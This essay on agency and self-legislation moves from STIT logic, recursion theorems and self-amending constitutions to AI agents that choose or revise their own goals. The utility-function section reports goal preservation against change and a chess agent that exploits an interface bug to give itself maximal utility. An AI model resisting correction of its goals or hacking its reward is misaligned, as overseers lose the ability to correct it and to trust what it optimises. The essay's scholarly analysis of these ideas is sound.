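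### The logic of "seeing to it that"

In the late 1980s Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began to develop STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which gives a precise way to state the difference between having a power and exercising it. It uses a branching tree like List's, in which each point is a *moment* and each complete path is a *history*. Unlike List's, this tree also groups the histories that pass through a moment into *choice cells*. When an agent acts, she selects a cell but not a single history within it, because other agents or chance may affect what happens next.

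Suppose a woman can toss a coin or leave it in her pocket, and suppose the result of a toss really is open. If she leaves the coin alone, she either catches her bus or misses it, and she has no influence over which. This gives us two cells and four histories:

| Cell | History | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| K1, she tosses | h1 | the coin lands heads |
| K1, she tosses | h2 | the coin lands tails |
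| K2, she doesn't toss | h3 | she catches the bus |
| K2, she doesn't toss | h4 | she misses the bus |

The two main definitions are:

- In a history h, the agent *sees to it that* p if p is true in every history in the cell that contains h.
- At a moment, the agent *can see to it that* p if there is at least one cell such that p is true in every history in it.

Let p be "the coin lands heads" and q be "the coin lands tails". In h1 the coin lands heads, but she doesn't see to it that it does, because h2 belongs to the same cell and the coin lands tails there. "p or q" is true in both h1 and h2, so in both she sees to it that p or q. In h3 she doesn't, since she never tosses the coin. But even in h3 she *can* see to it that p or q, because K1 is still one of her cells at that moment, so she has a power that she doesn't exercise.

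The model also shows that being able to ensure "p or q" doesn't imply being able to ensure p or being able to ensure q. K1 guarantees "p or q", but no cell guarantees p, which is false in h2 and throughout K2, or q, which is false in h1 and throughout K2. Ability differs here from ordinary possibility, since if it is possible that p or q, then it is possible that p or it is possible that q. The difference arises because "can see to it that" requires a cell in which *every* history contains the result. Kenny noticed this before STIT logic existed. Someone can pick a card from a pack and so make sure that he has a red or a black one, without being able to pick red or to pick black.

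The simple definition has the odd consequence that the woman sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever she does, because "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every history. A stricter version, which logicians call *deliberative* STIT, adds that the proposition must be false in at least one history through the moment. This rules out "2 + 2 = 4" but still allows the coin example, because "p or q" is false in h3.

This condition makes every power a two-way power. Suppose she can see to it that p in the stricter sense. Then some cell guarantees p, and p is false in some history, which must belong to a different cell. If she selects that other cell, she doesn't see to it that p in any of its histories, so she sees to it that she doesn't, which means she refrains. But her power to refrain follows from our assumption that there is more than one cell, which limits what this result proves.

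Nothing in the logic determines how histories are divided into cells. If we put h1 and h2 into separate cells, without changing anything that happens in them, the woman can now see to it that the coin lands heads. To decide which model is right, we have to know already whether she can control the coin. We could also treat a radioactive atom as the agent and give it one cell in which it decays within the hour and another in which it doesn't. It would then have a two-way power to decay or not decay. Some rules do limit how cells can be drawn, such as the rule that an agent can't choose between two histories before they separate, but they don't exclude the atom. So STIT logic can describe a power, but it doesn't explain what gives an agent that power.

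The model also leaves out the exercise of this power. We can ask what is true in h1 or in h3, but nothing in the model makes one of them the history that happens, or makes the woman select K1 rather than K2. The logic's inventors designed it to clarify claims about agency, not to explain how agency is possible, so this omission isn't a defect.

If we work out a program's cells from its code, we may find only one. Suppose a program chooses between goals A, B and C by using rule R. If R and the program's records together settle that it will choose B, it chooses B in every history through that moment. It then has only one cell, and in the stricter sense it can't see to it that it chooses B. We can give it three cells by leaving R out of the model, but that also leaves out the only thing that explains its choice.

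## Formal models of self-reference and closure

To model a program that chooses its own rule, we have to keep R in the model and let the program apply R to R. A theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows that a finite program can use a complete description of itself. The program doesn't have to contain an endless series of descriptions, each describing the one before it.

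### Programs that use their own code

Consider this instruction, in which "this phrase" means the words in quotation marks:

An instruction can reproduce itself when it is followed by its own quotation. One example is the sentence 'Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotes, and count the words: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotes, and count the words:"'. Writing the phrase as directed produces the same 26-word sentence.

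Someone who obeys the instruction copies out the phrase once without quotation marks and once with them. This reproduces the instruction word for word, and her count of 26 is the number of words in it. The instruction contains a copy of only its first half, along with directions for turning that half into the whole.

We could replace the counting with anything else a computer can do to a text, such as checking it for errors. This is the idea behind Kleene's recursion theorem. Let g be any computable function of a program's code *p* and an input *x*. Then there is a program *e* such that, for every *x*,

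*e*(*x*) = g(*e*, *x*)

By the recursion theorem, a programmer can include the step "get your own code" in any program. The circularity is harmless because the program treats its code as data, which it can read without having already run. Löb's theorem relies on the same kind of coding. But the recursion theorem guarantees only that the program can access its code. The function g, which the programmer chose, determines what the program does with it.

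An equivalent version of the theorem is about revision. For any computable procedure F that turns programs into programs, there is a program *e* that behaves in the same way as F(*e*) on every input. If programs represent laws and F represents an agent's scrutiny of them, the theorem guarantees a law that survives this scrutiny, but that law may never prescribe an action. Suppose that F turns each program into one that runs the original and adds 1 to its answer. No answer equals itself plus 1, so the only programs that F leaves unchanged in behaviour are those that never answer. F's version of such a program also never answers, because it waits forever for an answer to add 1 to.

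### A law one would adopt under itself

We can now write self-legislation as an equation. Let F(L) be the law that someone would adopt if he used law L to decide which law to have. A law that he gives himself by its own standard is then a fixed point:

L = F(L)

As an illustration, which I have made up, suppose that a salesman is considering three laws:

- P: do whatever earns you the most
- M: do whatever your manager wants
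- C: do whatever your customers want

If he lives by P, he will adopt whichever law would earn him the most. Under M he will adopt the law his manager would like him to have, and under C the one his customers would like him to have. Which law he adopts in each case depends on where he works.

| Where he works | F(P) | F(M) | F(C) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village shop | C | C | C | C |
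| Tourist resort | P | P | C | P and C |
| City dealership | M | C | P | none |

In the village, customers talk to each other, so a salesman who puts them first earns the most, and his manager knows it. He ends up with law C whichever law he starts with. The villagers' gossip explains this apparently successful self-legislation as much as anything about him does. The same man with the same three laws might have kept P at the resort.

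Tourists never return to the resort, so its manager would earn the most by caring only about earnings. If he starts with P, the law that puts profit first, he will therefore choose to keep it. The customers would still prefer that he put them first, so if he starts with C, the law that does so, he will keep C. Each law selects itself, so the manager keeps whichever one he started with.

The city dealership pays bonuses only to staff who follow orders, so P leads him to M. His manager is worried about complaints and wants him to put customers first, so M leads to C. The customers have noticed that salesmen eager for commission offer the biggest discounts, so C leads back to P. He can cycle through the three laws forever. If he stops, the law he is left with depends on where he started and when he stopped.

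There are 27 possible versions of F for three laws, because F can map each law to any of the three. Eight of them have no fixed point, twelve have exactly one and seven have more than one. Even when there is only one fixed point, the salesman may not reach it. If F maps C to itself but maps P and M to each other, a salesman who starts with P will never reach C.

When there are several fixed points, mathematicians often choose the smallest. Evans, Sergot and Stephenson (2019), in *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, use this idea in a logic of rules about which mental acts an agent must or may perform. Suppose an agent sees yellow and black stripes and hears buzzing, and the rules permit it to perceive a bee or a wasp but not to count anything as both. There are then three admissible outcomes, in which it perceives a bee, a wasp or neither. The pair of rules "Do *p*!" and "Don't do *p*!" has no admissible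 outcome. But if every rule has the form "if you are doing these things, then do that", there is exactly one smallest outcome. We find it by starting with what the agent is already doing and adding only what the rules require.

We can apply this to self-legislation by starting with no laws and the single rule "If you have law L, adopt L." Having L and not having L are both consistent with this rule, but the smallest solution is the one without L. So if a law can be adopted only on the basis of something already in place, a law that supports only itself is never adopted, which is a simple form of the Kantian paradox.

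### An amendment clause that amends itself

Constitutions raise a practical version of the problem. Under section 88 of Denmark's constitution, an amendment must pass parliament, pass again unchanged after a general election, and then win approval in a referendum. Suppose the Danes used this procedure to replace section 88 with a clause that let parliament amend the constitution by a simple majority. Most lawyers would accept the result. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought it was a puzzle, which he set out most fully in a 1969 article.

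Ross's first objection was that a clause about itself has no complete meaning, because to say what it applies to we have to state the clause, including the part about what it applies to, and so on. His second was that the new clause seems to get its validity from the old one by an inference whose conclusion contradicts its premise. The premise is that only the old procedure can change the constitution, and the conclusion is that a different procedure can. Such a conclusion can't follow unless the premise contradicts itself.

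His solution was to add an unwritten higher norm. Under this norm, people must obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. The norm stays the same when section 88 changes, so there is no contradiction. But nobody enacted the higher norm, and nobody can use section 88 to change it.

H. L. A. Hart, who had replied to an earlier version of the puzzle, thought no higher norm was necessary. A clause can apply to itself harmlessly if it also applies to other things, and the contradiction disappears once we add dates. The old procedure is valid until the Danes use it to adopt a new one, and the new one is valid afterwards. This seems right. The instruction that counts its own words also shows that a text can refer to itself without being endless. But Hart's reply explains only how authority passes from the old clause to the new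 one, not how the old clause got its authority.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber accepts that the contradiction is real if laws get their validity by inference from earlier laws, but he concludes that they don't. He argues that an amended clause is valid if people and officials accept it as law. This lets a constitution amend itself without logical difficulty, and it moves the source of authority from the clause to the people who accept it. A program that rewrites its own rules has no citizens to accept the result, so we have to ask what could play their part.

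### A machine that writes its own rules

Richard Evans, a computer scientist, has used Kant's self-legislating agent as the specification for a machine that reprograms itself. He starts from the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant asks how a mind turns a stream of sensations into experience of a single world. On Evans's reading, it does so by making rules and applying them to what it senses. In his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022, edited by Kim and Schönecker), Evans describes the mind as constantly writing the program it then runs, and stresses that it isn't following rules from elsewhere.

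*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the Apperception Engine, the system Evans built on this basis. It takes a short sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains them. For example, if a light sensor reads on, off, on, off, the engine might construct a rule that on leads to off and off leads to on. It might also posit an object that no sensor detects, such as a switch. A full theory consists of objects, concepts, starting conditions, causal rules and constraints. The engine can then use the theory to predict later readings and fill in missing ones.

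The engine may construct any theory that explains the readings and meets four conditions of unity:

- spatial: a chain of relations connects all the objects
- conceptual: constraints connect all the concepts, for instance by making "on" and "off" exclude each other
- static: everything true at one moment satisfies the constraints
- temporal: causal rules link each state to the next

The engine did noticeably worse when the researchers switched off any one of the four conditions. They tested it on nursery tunes, partly hidden objects, and the number and letter sequences of intelligence tests, where the full engine matched human performance. None of its inputs was longer than 300 bits.

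The programmers took the four conditions from Kant, so the engine didn't legislate them. Evans answers that they aren't imposed from outside, because they are the minimum required for there to be a subject who does the constructing. Readings that the engine hadn't unified wouldn't amount to anyone's view of a world. This defence is reasonable, and it resembles the constitutivist's defence of the norms of agency.

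However, the defence doesn't cover everything the programmers supplied. For any sequence of readings, the engine can produce an endless series of ever more complex theories that meet all four conditions, so it needs a way to choose. Evans made it favour shorter theories and, other things being equal, theories that draw finer distinctions. Without the second preference, it could sort all its readings into a single class, so that nothing ever changed and a theory with no causal rules explained everything. The engine evaluates such theories and rejects them. Evans says that Kant offers no guidance on how to choose, and that he is going beyond Kant here. So when several sets of rules pass the test of self-legislation, the programmer's preferences decide which one the engine adopts.

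Kant thought that people should never settle for a fixed set of rules, and Evans agrees that a mind has to keep revising its rules as new sensations arrive. His engine can revise its rules, but it doesn't revise the preferences by which it chooses them.

The engine also doesn't act, and its only goal is to explain its readings. Its designers left actions to later work, and Evans and colleagues likewise leave Kant's moral rules for another occasion. Evans does point out a parallel, since Kant's moral agent may adopt any maxims that pass the test of the categorical imperative. A practical version of the engine could construct maxims and keep those that pass. But the test allows a person to become a violinist or a nurse, so the machine would again need some way to choose among the remaining maxims, and that method would determine its particular goals.

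### Systems that make their own parts

The engine depends on parts that it didn't make. Some theoretical biologists have looked for a form of organisation in which everything that makes something is also made inside the system. In the late 1950s the American biologist Robert Rosen began to describe cells in this way, as *metabolism-repair systems*. Such a system has three maps:

- metabolism, f, turns nutrients into products: f(a) = b
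- repair, Φ, uses the products to make metabolism again: Φ(b) = f
- replication, β, uses metabolism to make repair again: β(f) = Φ

Metabolism here stands for something like the cell's enzymes, which wear out and need replacing. The list seems to require a fourth map to make β, then a fifth to make the fourth, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by requiring that no two of the available repair maps produce the same f from b. Then b and f together determine which repair map is in place. β is the map from f back to Φ, and b determines it. The product b can therefore serve as β, and the system needs no fourth map.

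A toy version with numbers shows how this works. Metabolism multiplies by 2 and turns the nutrient, 3, into the product, 6. Repair multiplies by ⅓ and turns 6 into 2, the number that defines metabolism. Replication divides by the product, 6, and turns 2 into ⅓, the number that defines repair. Apart from the nutrient, every number in the loop comes from the others. Rosen's condition would fail if the product were 0, because every repair map would turn 0 into 0.

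But suppose metabolism multiplies by 5. The product is then 15, repair turns 15 into 5, and dividing 5 by 15 gives ⅓ again. Any number except 0 would work as well. The loop preserves whichever metabolism it has but doesn't explain why it has that one. The salesman at the resort was in the same position with P and C.

Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no computer could simulate a system closed in this way, so organisms aren't machines. Other researchers have disputed his proof. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions as inputs, including themselves, and concluded that it is computable. The toy version also shows that a computer can solve equations of this form. A computer running the equations isn't itself closed, because a factory made its chips, but that doesn't support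 Rosen's claim, which was about what computers can compute. Even if his claim were right, it would show only that computers can't simulate organisms, not that organisms determine themselves.

In 2015, Maël Montévil and Mossio proposed a less abstract idea, *closure of constraints*. A constraint, in their sense, affects a process but is not changed by it over the period in question. For example, a blood vessel channels the flow of blood and is unchanged by a single heartbeat, though its walls wear out over months and other processes have to repair them. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that maintains the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. The heart and the vessels meet this condition because the heart drives the blood that nourishes the vessel walls, and the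 vessels deliver blood to the heart's muscle.

As with Korsgaard's tree, the circle is benign because it extends over time. The heart only has to last long enough for the vessels to help maintain it. Under the definition, food and oxygen can come from outside, since closure applies to the constraints and not to the material that flows through them.

Mossio and Leonardo Bich call this self-determination, because an organism's activity helps to produce the conditions of its own existence. Their account explains well how something can be its own ground in the constitutive sense. But as we saw with the bacterium, a system can maintain itself without giving itself principles. As in the toy loop, closure also does not explain why one set of constraints exists rather than another. For organisms, ancestry and evolution would explain this.

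### The causal-constitutive loop

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, think that most work on closure addresses the wrong question. It explains how living things maintain themselves, whereas they want to know how the causes of a system's actions can originate inside it. They also think that a loop made only of causes can't have a starting point, any more than chickens and eggs can. So they build loops from two relations. Causation takes time. Constitution doesn't, because a clock changes at the same moment as the gears that make it up. Their simplest system has four equations:

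b := F(a)

c₀ := G(b)

c₁ := H(b)

F :∼ B(c₀, c₁)

The sign := marks causation, and :∼ marks constitution. An outside influence *a* causes *b* through a mechanism F. *b* causes *c*₀ and *c*₁, which together make up F. A change in F therefore changes *b*, which changes *c*₀ and *c*₁. This forms two loops, one through *c*₀ and one through *c*₁, and the system consists of everything in them. *a* is outside the system because nothing in the system affects it.

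They add four prohibitions:

1. Only mechanisms can have constituents. Variables can't.
2. No loop may consist of causes alone.
3. Constitution mustn't collapse into *supervenience*, where one thing can't change unless a certain other thing does.
4. The effect *b* mustn't itself be part of the mechanism F that produces it.

The third prohibition is meant to answer an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If F can't change without a change in *c*, then F seemingly can't also cause changes in *c*, since a cause should be able to vary separately from its effect. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that a mechanism needs at least two constituents that someone could manipulate independently.

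A second constituent probably doesn't help. F still can't change unless *c*₀ or *c*₁ changes, so it supervenes on the pair. Ohmura and colleagues' notation lets a single variable stand for a list of numbers, so we could write the pair as one variable *c*, and by their rule the system would no longer count as self-determining. They could correctly reply that being able to manipulate two parts separately is a physical fact that doesn't depend on notation. But Kim's argument still applies to the pair, just as it did to the single variable.

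The definition also includes very simple devices. Imagine a thermostat with two settings, a target temperature and a heating strength. The outdoor temperature *a* affects the room temperature *b* by way of the heating mechanism F, which the two settings make up. If the device adjusts both settings according to the room temperature, it fits all four equations. And if we substitute the equations into each other and add time steps, we get

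b(t+1) = F(a(t)), where F = B(G(b(t)), H(b(t)))

Given the starting temperature and the weather, this determines everything the device will ever do. G and H specify how the settings respond to the room. They count as inside the system because their causes and effects are inside it, but an engineer chose them and nothing in the loop can change them. The model was meant to show that a system can be open to outside causes and still have causes of its own, and it does, but self-determination in the sense that interests philosophers requires more.

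### Whether the upper level floats free

In Ohmura and colleagues' more ambitious two-level model, a law *P*, which serves as the "I", changes the equations that a lower level is set up to satisfy. They present the model as a scientific form of agent causation, and their main claim is that the upper level isn't just a summary of what the lower one does.

To see how it works, suppose that a machine stores two numbers, 3 and 4, which define two functions. X₁ multiplies its input by 3, and X₂ adds 4 to its input. These functions supervene on the stored numbers, because "multiply by 3" can't change unless the 3 does. Now suppose the machine has to satisfy the equation X₁X₂ = X₂X₁, which means that the order of the two functions makes no difference. For an input *d*, the two sides differ by

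3(*d* + 4) − (3*d* + 4) = 8

The lower level reduces this error by adjusting the stored numbers, for example by moving the 4 towards 0. The upper level holds an *index sequence*, a list such as [1, 2] and [2, 1] that specifies the two sides of the equation. When *P* rearranges the list, the machine has a new equation to satisfy, and the stored numbers start to change again.

Ohmura and colleagues admit that the functions X₁ and X₂ have no causal effect of their own. Suppose the next lower-level state depends on the present state *x* and on a function X that *x* determines. Then we can replace X with its definition in terms of *x*, and X drops out of the equation. They call such a function an *epiphenomenon*, because it accompanies what happens without affecting it. But they say the index sequence is different. Someone could change [1, 2] to [2, 1] without changing the 3 or the 4, so the sequence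 doesn't supervene on the base, and the law *P* can be independent of the lower level's law.

A real machine would have to keep the list in some physical memory, such as a row of switches, so no one could change the list without changing a switch. The claim is true only because the model's base includes just the physical quantities that determine X₁ and X₂. If the base also includes the switches, the index sequence supervenes on it, and we can make the same substitution as before. Let *m* be the state of the switches and *c* the list they encode. Wherever *c* appears in the lower level's law, we can replace it with *m* and the code that connects *m* to *c*. The law *P* then describes how some switches affect others. So by the reasoning that made X₁ and X₂ epiphenomena, the index sequence is one too.

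This doesn't make the model useless. Ohmura and colleagues never claim that the upper level violates physical law, and they regard hardware differences that don't affect function as inessential. The machine also really does have one part that sets targets and another that pursues them, and an engineer could alter the targets separately. But in the program with goals A, B and C, R already set the goal and another part pursued it, so the incompatibilist's objection to that program applies here too.

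Ohmura and colleagues concede that it isn't yet fully clear how the system determines "meaningful" goals, and this concession is important. *P* can spell out any number of equations, so the machine will never run out of new targets. But nothing in the model explains why it should matter to the machine whether X₁X₂ equals X₂X₁. A device that shuffled the list of equations at random would start just as many movements from within.

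### Unpredictability

The models so far try to locate the source of an agent's acts inside it. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, instead looks for a mark of autonomy that outsiders could recognise, and proposes that nobody can fully predict an autonomous agent. An agent counts as autonomous on this account if it meets three conditions:

- its internal states don't depend only on what is happening around it now
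- its own internal logic helps to generate its actions
- it can both read from its environment and write to it

The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Azadi describes how to set up an autonomous agent as a universal computer, one that can run any program. The agent's internal states serve as the computer's states, and the agent uses its environment as memory. A general method for predicting whether the agent would ever reach a given state could then determine whether any given program stops, so no such method exists.

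The three conditions don't guarantee that an agent can run any program. A thermostat that stores the last hour's temperatures and uses them to control when the heating switches on meets all three. But it has only a few possible states, so we can't set it up as a universal computer. Azadi avoids this problem by also assuming that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, and the argument depends mostly on that assumption.

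A universal computer also needs unlimited memory, as Azadi acknowledges. Suppose an agent and its surroundings together have 10 bits of memory, and nothing else affects them. They have 1,024 possible states, so if each state determines the next, they must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat the same cycle from then on. We can find out whether the agent will ever do something by watching it for that long. With realistic amounts of memory, this would take far longer than anyone could wait, so the agent might be unpredictable in practice, but the question would still be decidable.

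Even with unlimited memory, the result is only that no single method works for every starting state, which doesn't make any particular agent unpredictable. A universal computer running a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to predict, although the same computer could run programs that nobody can predict.

Even if every autonomous agent were unpredictable, an unpredictable system need not be autonomous. The double pendulum isn't, and neither is Rule 110, Azadi's own example of an unpredictable process. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting pattern, the row can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what it will do. But a table with eight entries determines every change, and nobody thinks the cells choose their colours.

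Azadi also claims that artificial intelligence can't have genuine agency however complex it becomes, because it only follows algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, which builds an autonomous agent out of a Turing machine's instructions. If that agent is autonomous, following an algorithm doesn't rule out autonomy. If it isn't, the three conditions don't define autonomy.

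## Designing agents that choose their own goals

Whether or not Azadi is right about algorithms, engineers build systems that set some of their own goals, and we can ask how much each system's designer had to decide in advance. Suppose a company sells a gardening robot.

### What the designer fixes

The owner might tell the robot to grow as many tomatoes as it can and let it choose subgoals, such as putting up a trellis or keeping slugs away. The designer has fixed the aim, and usually also which subgoals are acceptable. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes an agent with five layers of goals. From top to bottom, they are a safety constitution that nothing can change, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an objective for improving itself and its current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. When the owner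 sets no new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal of its own, but only if the subgoal serves the mission, needs no new permissions, has a measurable result, stays within a budget and is reversible. The agent therefore has some discretion over how to pursue its mission but cannot choose a different one.

The owner could instead list tomatoes, roses and a lawn, and let the robot choose one. As in the program with goals A, B and C, the designer has fixed both the list and the rule for choosing from it, such as picking whatever suits the soil.

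A robot could also make up goals that nobody listed, if it has some criterion for telling which are worth pursuing. One popular criterion is *learning progress*, or how fast the agent is improving. Suppose that over the past week the robot's success rate at grafting fruit trees rose from 20% to 50%, its success rate at watering rose from 98% to 99%, and its success rate at guessing where the next bird will land stayed at 3%. It improved most at grafting, so it practises that until nearly all its grafts succeed, then moves on to something else. If it looked for novelty instead, it might watch birds forever, because they would keep surprising it. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which trains language-model agents to predict their own learning progress, favours this criterion partly because it avoids that problem. The designer may not foresee that the robot will take up grafting, but she has decided what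 makes a goal worth pursuing. Evans's engine likewise wrote its own rules but kept its programmers' preference for short ones.

Finally, the robot might revise its criterion. After a year of pursuing learning progress, it might decide that the hedgehogs' welfare is what matters. The designer doesn't fix the robot's aims permanently, but she still supplied its first criterion and the process by which it changes its criteria.

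In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success are its own. A system that learns from examples labelled by people can't evaluate its own behaviour and doesn't have its own standards. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to get more reward, can evaluate long stretches of its own behaviour, but someone else has defined the reward. Rafiee and Sutton think that agents driven by learning progress depend less on outside standards, but that no artificial agent yet has standards that arise from its own organisation. Only a robot that revises its criterion of success even seems to have such standards, so it matters whether the revision could be the robot's own doing.

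### Changing a utility function

Suppose the robot's utility function, u0, counts kilograms of tomatoes. The robot can keep u0 or switch to u1, which counts pebbles in the garden. If it keeps u0, it will look after the plants and harvest 10 kilograms. If it switches, it will neglect them and only 2 kilograms will ripen, but the garden already has 100 pebbles. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that whether an agent makes such a switch depends on how it evaluates the future.

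| How the robot evaluates its options | Keep u0 | Switch to u1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By u0, allowing for how it will behave after a switch | 10 | 2 | keeps u0 |
| By whichever function it will then have | 10 | 100 | switches |
| By u0, assuming that it will behave the same either way | 10 | 10 | either |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents *realistic*, *hedonistic* and *ignorant*. The ignorant robot doesn't predict that it will stop watering the plants once its goal concerns only pebbles, so it might switch to that goal by accident.

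The realistic robot keeps u0 because a robot that cares about pebbles won't grow many tomatoes. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain won't change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extended this to agents that break ties in any way. They proved that if a realistic agent starts out behaving optimally, every later version of it will do just as well, judged by the original utility function. The robot may therefore rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't start pursuing pebbles at the expense of tomatoes.

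This protects u0 from good changes as well as silly ones. If u1 measured the health of the whole garden, and switching to it still meant 8 kilograms fewer tomatoes, the robot would reject it too. It would adopt u1 only if this brought it more tomatoes, for instance because a neighbour gave some to robots that looked after hedgehogs. So the robot uses u0 to decide whether to keep u0, as with the salesman's law of profit at the resort, and the designer's first choice governs the robot permanently.

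The result assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows what each modification will do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that the result no longer holds when the agent's rationality is limited. A robot that misjudges one modification may become worse at judging the next, so its goals could gradually move away from u0. But the robot wouldn't have chosen its new goals, because they would result from its mistakes.

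The hedonistic robot can abandon u0, but it does so by wrongly comparing numbers in different units, 100 pebbles under u1 and 10 kilograms under u0. If u1 counted pebbles by the dozen, switching would score about 8 and the robot would keep u0, even though the garden would be the same. Everitt and colleagues limit the utility of each moment to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't solve the problem, because no function can beat one that gives everything a 1. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install such a function, after which it gets the maximum utility whether or not it wins.

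Suppose we add a higher standard, v, which evaluates utility functions instead of gardens. If v gives the tomato function 4, the pebble function 1 and the healthy-garden function 7, the robot adopts the healthy-garden function. But the designer chose v. If the robot can't revise v, she has still fixed its criterion, one level up. If it can, it has to evaluate the revision somehow. Using v would entrench v, using the replacement would favor replacements that are easy to satisfy, and using a still higher standard raises the same question again. Strawson's Basic Argument has the same structure, with principles P1 and P2 in place of the standards.

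### Uncertainty about what to value

Instead of giving the robot a finished utility function, a designer could leave it uncertain about which one is right and let it learn. Suppose that the robot is to do what its owner wants. It starts with a 50% probability that she wants tomatoes and a 50% probability that she wants hedgehogs. Its designer has told it that the owner would smile at a hedgehog with a probability of 80% if she wanted hedgehogs, and 20% if she wanted tomatoes. When she smiles at one, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

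P(hedgehogs | smile) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second designer might think that people smile at hedgehogs out of politeness. Her robot would treat a smile as equally likely in both cases and stay at 50%. A robot that began by giving hedgehogs a probability of zero would stay at zero however often the owner smiled. So each robot's eventual goal depends on its *prior* (the probabilities it started with) and its rule for interpreting evidence. The designer has now supplied both, and the robot could revise them only by some further standard.

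Such a robot has a reason to accept new evidence because its fixed aim is to satisfy its owner, whatever she wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning instead replaced the utility function each time, a realistic agent would turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because every replacement is a loss by its present function.

Other proposals give up the fixed aim. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a "Self Modification Function" that could rebuild a system's evaluative criteria and goals, for example when it meets new social norms. The function's stated purpose, long-term adaptation to the environment, is itself a standard that somebody chose. *Free agents*, an online post, describes an agent whose designer chooses only its starting evaluation of the world. The agent learns to reason because reasoning helps it get what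 it initially values. It then occasionally uses reasoning to update its evaluation, much as a philosopher might change her mind about what is good.

This is probably the closest of these designs to how people come by their values. But the post doesn't specify the update in detail, and doing so is most of the difficulty. If the agent accepts only updates it approves of under its present evaluation, it will behave like the realistic robot. If the update happens automatically, the result depends on the starting evaluation, what the agent has learned about the world and how it has learned to reason. The author acknowledges this, and accepts that in a simple enough environment the agent might never learn to reason or revise anything.

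A self-revising agent might also lose the ability to revise itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes that increase an agent's utility can make it worse at learning later, until correction no longer affects it. The nine-year-old's sharing seemed her own because she could revise her values, and such an agent could not revise its values, even if it had made the changes itself.

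### What agents do without a task

Researchers call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", if it sets its own goals and learns by pursuing them. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues described putting a robot dog on a play mat with toys and rewarding it for learning progress. The robot went from moving at random to biting and batting the toys. By 2020, simulated agents could make up new goals by recombining words from descriptions they had received. In 2023 the language model GPT-4 directed Voyager, an agent that proposed its own tasks in the video game Minecraft, but its prompt specified the ultimate goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. In all these systems, people supplied the criterion for choosing goals.

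More recent experiments try to leave out the criterion. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models three times each, with ten cycles per run, and passed each cycle's output to the next. The prompt told the models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could store memories and send messages to an operator, who replied briefly.

Seven of the eighteen agents gave themselves projects. One read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it and then looked for bugs in the program, which it could not run. Four agents ran experiments on themselves. One of these predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. No agent asked for more capabilities or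 tried to continue past the end of its session.

These results show that a language model can find something to do when given no task, but they are much weaker evidence that it decides for itself what to do. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If we can predict what an agent will do from which company trained it, then the training probably explains its choice of goal better than anything that happened during the run. Szeider likewise attributes the behaviour to training on human writing. The prompt wasn't neutral either, since it described the agent as designed for continuous exploration. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares models with people, but a model that chooses differently from people could still be choosing as its training disposed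 it to.

We can't settle the matter by asking the models. Szeider had each of them rate all eighteen records, including its own, on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the Claude Opus records an average of 8.7, while GPT-5 gave the same records 1.3.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate simulated islands for thirty hours each. They gave the agents no task. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept its files, in which it recorded events and techniques.

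The agents built towers, climbed, bowled the rock at cubes and tested the physics of throwing. One noted early on that the rock couldn't be placed on anything. It later tried again from higher up, succeeded, and then discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. Although the agents all started in the same state, they developed differently. Eight recorded reaching the island's highest point. Another never climbed onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. Afterwards the researchers set four tests, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and agents that had spent thirty hours on the island generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse on the test that required that technique.

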